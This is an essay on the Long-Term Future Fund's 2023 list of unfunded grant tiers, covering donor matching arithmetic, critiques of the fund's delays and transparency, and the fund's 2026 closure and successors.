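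The August tiers had drawn a stronger response. A Forum moderator curated that post, which gave it a prominent place on the site, and said it had made them much more likely to recommend the LTFF. The moderator had been sad to hear that EA Funds would stop publishing all its grants, and thought the tiers largely made up for that. By November the format was familiar and the fund was less short of money, which may explain why fewer people commented.

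### Would the list put applicants off?

Parikh himself wrote in a footnote that the list might discourage some promising projects from applying. He thought transparency was worth the risk, and he directed nervous readers to a post about imposter syndrome.

Much of the discussion in the comments was about how the list would affect potential applicants. The reader who wanted to see grants from just above the bar argued that people close to it matter most, because applicants far below it would be wasting their time and those far above it are probably confident enough to apply anyway. Another commenter thought this was overstated, because most people are bad at judging their own chances. If so, the list could also deter strong applicants. For example, an engineer with ten years' experience might see that the fund had rejected one with seven and decide not to apply.

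Others pointed out that Parikh had written the list for donors, and that a rejected applicant loses little except time and motivation. The fund replied that reading applications does take some of its resources, but that applicants should basically ignore this, since more applications nearly always help. That is good advice for someone with a job, but less so for someone who has to decide between a grant and another offer, because the fund was then taking about two months on average to answer.

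Another commenter proposed a competition on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build models that make predictions from data. Entrants would predict which applications the LTFF accepted, and applicants could then revise a draft until it looked promising. The fund declined, calling a data science contest "massively overkill" because it had only ever accepted fewer than a thousand applications. It also worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Applicants would have learned to write proposals that resembled past winners, whether or not their projects were better.

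### The donor's decision

Parikh sensibly advises donors to weigh these projects against their next-best option, but that requires knowing about the alternatives, and the post describes only the LTFF's side of the comparison. Parikh admitted that he did not have a great sense of which projects more established organisations were narrowly excluding. He was seriously considering spending some of the next four months finding out, because the answer might persuade the fund to support larger organisations instead. A donor in November was therefore also trusting the fund to decide well between larger organisations and projects like those in the post.

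Zhang had attempted part of the comparison two months earlier, in the fund's Ask Us Anything. Zhang guessed that the LTFF's marginal grants were at least as good per dollar as those of any other reasonably large funder concerned with the long-term future. Zhang thought they were noticeably better than those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had made some rather bad grants without, as far as Zhang could see, more big successes to compensate. Zhang thought it was too soon to judge newer funders such as Manifund. Zhang described these judgements as low in rigour, and was raising money for the LTFF when making them.

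Donors who would otherwise give outside the field can make a simpler comparison. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the fund's December 2024 appeal, equates $1 million with 200,000 to 250,000 delivered bednets. At that rate, the ten November grants would have cost the same as 93,000 to 117,000 nets. The appeal also estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, close to what the November list implies.

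Some readers wanted to choose between real projects. In the Ask Us Anything, one requested a public database of the applications that the fund would have supported if it had the money, ideally with their scores. The fund offered a fictional example instead. The reader explained that a database would let donors fund projects directly, with the LTFF's endorsement as a signal of quality. Composite grants protect applicants' privacy, but donors can't fund them directly. A donor who liked only the lie detector project could give only to the LTFF as a whole.

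### What the match was worth

With Open Philanthropy's 2:1 match, donors could have covered the $467,000 list for about $156,000. Donations of $470,000 would have used up the rest of the match and brought the fund $1.41 million, enough to cover the list three times.

These figures make the match look more generous than it was, because Open Philanthropy would have spent its share on something else. Zhang gave two examples of how to allow for this in the comments on Zhang and Parikh's August appeal. Suppose a dollar that Open Philanthropy keeps does v times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. A donor who gives $1 adds $1 to the LTFF and moves another $2 there from uses worth v each. The total value, in LTFF dollars, is

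1 + 2(1 − v).

Each donated dollar is worth $1.20 if v is 0.9 and $2.80 if v is 0.1. The match adds nothing if v is 1. If v is 1.5, the donation is worth nothing overall, because the loss to Open Philanthropy's other grants cancels it out.

Zhang's September forecast that the two funders' bars would soon be similar suggests that v was not far below 1 in November. However, Open Philanthropy had a large reserve and might have kept the money for years, and Zhang was very unsure what its last dollar was worth. When Michael St Jules asked Parikh about this in August, Parikh did not have a good sense of the answer either.

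The formula also assumes that nobody else would have claimed the matching money. On 21 December, Zhang announced that donors had filled the match, almost six weeks before the offer was due to end. Someone who gave $1,000 in November therefore probably used $2,000 of matching money that later donors would otherwise have claimed. Unless the match persuaded those later donors to give, the November gift raised the fund's total by about $1,000, not $3,000. Donors could have guessed this at the time, since the match was already 73% full and people give most in December.

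### Doubts about the fund

A reader of the Ask Us Anything asked why Open Philanthropy did not pay for these projects if they were so good. One possible answer is that, as St Jules suspected, Open Philanthropy no longer rated the fund highly enough. He had pointed out in August that Open Philanthropy had raised its own bar, and that about half of its earlier grants in this area would no longer have met it.

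An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, replied to the reader that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open applications for technical AI safety research, and only one person there worked full-time on grants in that field. It had never seen most of the LTFF's applicants, which explains why it had not funded particular ones. But the reply does not address St Jules's doubt, which was about the fund as a whole, and Open Philanthropy knew the fund well. Zhang saw weak evidence both ways, because other funders had given the LTFF money to distribute but no institution had offered to cover its shortfall.

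In their August appeal, Zhang and Parikh had also listed reasons not to donate. One was that small grants support a community of people who live on grants when they might do more good in a technology company, government or a university. They called this a structural problem and did not expect to solve it. On the November list, it applies most clearly to the $130,000 for independent alignment research. It applies less clearly to the engineer, the Washington job-seeker and the British think-tank fellow, who were all trying to get into ordinary jobs.

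*A Qualitative Case for LTFF* partly answers this by noting that AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and that people who hope to work for one may be reluctant to criticise it. Researchers with other sources of income can speak more freely, which is a reason to fund some of them. But a donor would still want to know whether the particular researcher was likely to produce anything useful.

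A commenter called sapphire had a more basic objection, which was that AI safety might be a front for making AI more capable. Sapphire pointed to fund associates' ties to the AI company Anthropic, and would otherwise have wired the fund $300,000 to $400,000. With the match, that gift would have been worth $900,000 to $1.2 million to the LTFF. Several fund managers responded on LessWrong, a related forum. In the Ask Us Anything, one fund manager urged rejected applicants not to take jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies. That advice makes the manager's intentions clear, but the research could still advance capabilities. Most of the money on the November list would have gone to projects that involve interpretability, and people who understand a network better may also be able to build a stronger one.

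### Slow answers

The most discussed complaint in the Ask Us Anything was about delays. A reader named Ryan noted that the fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks, although the average wait was already about that long. He had also heard that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after a deadline passed. He argued that if the LTFF could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

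Zhang called this very fair and suggested Manifund as a faster option. Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about all the established funders in effective altruism, and he thought the LTFF compared well given that it had evaluated more than 1,000 applications with mostly part-time staff. Another commenter, who had long raised money for nonprofits, guessed that 80% of institutional funders take longer than two months.

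The fund's defenders also blamed the delays on a sudden rise in its workload. Bergal's count supports this explanation, since applications had more than quadrupled since 2020. One critic accepted it, but another commenter replied that the surge had lasted between eight months and two years, long enough for the fund to have changed its systems. Lack of money made the delays worse, because managers held good applications in the hope of more donations and spent longer on close decisions. Donations could therefore also have sped up decisions a little.

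### Whether anyone could check its judgement

Forum users later argued about a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game meant to raise awareness of AI risk. The grant covered six months of a developer's time, and the game never came out. One critic thought the grant was a mistake from the start and that the charity evaluator GiveWell would have spent the money better.

A fund manager conceded that LTFF grants got far less analysis than GiveWell's. The average LTFF grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so it would make no sense to put the same effort into each. The fund saw its grants as seed money for projects with a small chance of mattering a great deal.

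The critic estimated that the $100,000 could save about 25 lives through global health work. A commenter replied that anyone would prefer a 0.001% chance of averting catastrophe to saving 25 lives, so the two were disagreeing about the size of the effect. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a chance of about 1 in 320 million of preventing everyone's death would match saving 25 lives in expectation.

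Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, and the critic doubted that anyone could tell whether the effect was positive. The game might inspire someone to work on AI safety, or it might put people off the subject by convincing them that effective altruists waste money. The critic also complained that a fund which expects most of its grants to fail never has to admit that a grant was a mistake.

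This last point counts against the November list too. The video game was a real grant, so outsiders could find out what happened to it and argue about the result, which they can't do with a composite. Zhang and Parikh had said in August that they were working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants. Those evaluations would have given donors better evidence than more descriptions of future grants.

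In a related complaint in June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, called on funders to publish written criteria and award points for each, as many traditional foundations do. The LTFF had rejected the group with a form letter in March 2024. The head considered the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5 a start, but thought it only turned a manager's overall impression into a number. An LTFF manager replied that no functional fund had formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles.

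The worry about Goodhart's law also came up here. The group's head responded by comparing grant criteria to a restaurant inspection. Owners know in advance what the inspector will check, but the easiest way to pass is still to keep the kitchen clean. The comparison holds if the criteria closely match what the funder wants. It is less clear what would count as a clean kitchen for the independent alignment researcher's theory of value.

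The same critic had found no direct political advocacy in the August tiers, which suggested a bias towards research. The November list weakens that claim slightly, since the Washington applicant planned to lobby and nearly got a grant. The fund may also have had less freedom than the critic assumed. One manager understood that it might not legally be able to fund some political projects because it was part of a charity.

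Other readers thought the fund was too cautious. In a comment on the December 2024 appeal, *Less concerned about PR risks than most funders*, one commenter suspected that the LTFF was still rejecting good projects because they might look bad, and advised donors who didn't mind that risk to find those projects themselves.

### After the post

The match filled five weeks after the post appeared, but this does not show that the post caused it. The fund had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September and only about $180,000 more by mid-November, so donations clearly sped up afterwards. They would probably have sped up anyway, since Zhang had estimated on 1 September that an ordinary year-end appeal would bring in $1 million to $2 million, far more than the $470,000 needed.

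The LTFF won no money in the Donation Election, in which 341 voters distributed points among two dozen candidates and the three winners shared $34,856. It came second on the first count, with 10% of the points, but finished fourth. In each round the organisers removed the candidate with the fewest points and gave its voters' points to their remaining choices, which helped candidates with broad support. Only 28% of voters had given the LTFF any points, compared with 33% and 37% for the two funds that overtook it.

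Third place was worth $10,657, enough to fund the immigration lawyer on Parikh's list. The post had left comparisons with other charities to its readers, and one voter would have loved more debate about whether to support the LTFF or ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on feeding people after a global disaster.

### The closure

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that the LTFF would close. In the announcement, Parikh explained that AI safety had few other funders when the fund began in 2017, but that several now made many grants for research, policy and career changes. He and the other managers also had work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders choose grants together.

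Parikh's other reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Many of the grants he found most exciting were legally awkward for the charity, including grants to individuals and work close to policy or advocacy. These grants took up a lot of time, and he had begun to rule out some ideas in advance. All ten entries on the November list were for individuals, so the problem affected the fund's usual grants as well as its odder ones.

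About $3.7 million remained, nearly eight times the cost of the ten projects the fund could not afford in 2023. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If the LTFF, with $2.8 million, and another funder, with $10 million, both chose a $50,000 project, the LTFF would pay about $11,000. *Lightcone Commons* lists $10 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, if others match it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Open Philanthropy. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, one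 of the evaluators expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Applications closed on 23 August, and the organisers promised recommendations by 23 October.

Because Habryka had a role on both sides, Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have been up to $140,000. A reader welcomed this but thought the greater risk was that evaluators would favour friends and former colleagues. The reader thought that was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as people admitted it.

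The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and a narrower purpose. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Eight of the ten November projects would fit. The $7,000 grant for research on social norms is slightly below that range, and the Australian project is out of scope because the new fund supports nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

The LTFF was short of money in 2023, but Lundin's fund expects money to be plentiful soon and the field to have too few organisations able to use it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. On this view, small early grants are valuable mainly because they help people start organisations that can use the money. But the new fund began with only about $1 million and was asking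 for several times more, so it was still short of money itself.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people to assess applications, rather than a lack of organisations. A commenter there could not understand why Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was begging for more grantmakers while organisations that other funders had already found and recommended still lacked money. Parikh doubted that more hours of evaluation would help most. He thought the field needed to get better at noticing important ideas that others had overlooked.

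Donors currently have less outside advice than they did in 2023. Giving What We Can, which assesses charitable funds, had relied on the LTFF and one other fund for its recommendations on catastrophic risk. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that both are closing. Giving What We Can will not apply its assessment of the LTFF to the new fund, which has a different team. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made some grants.
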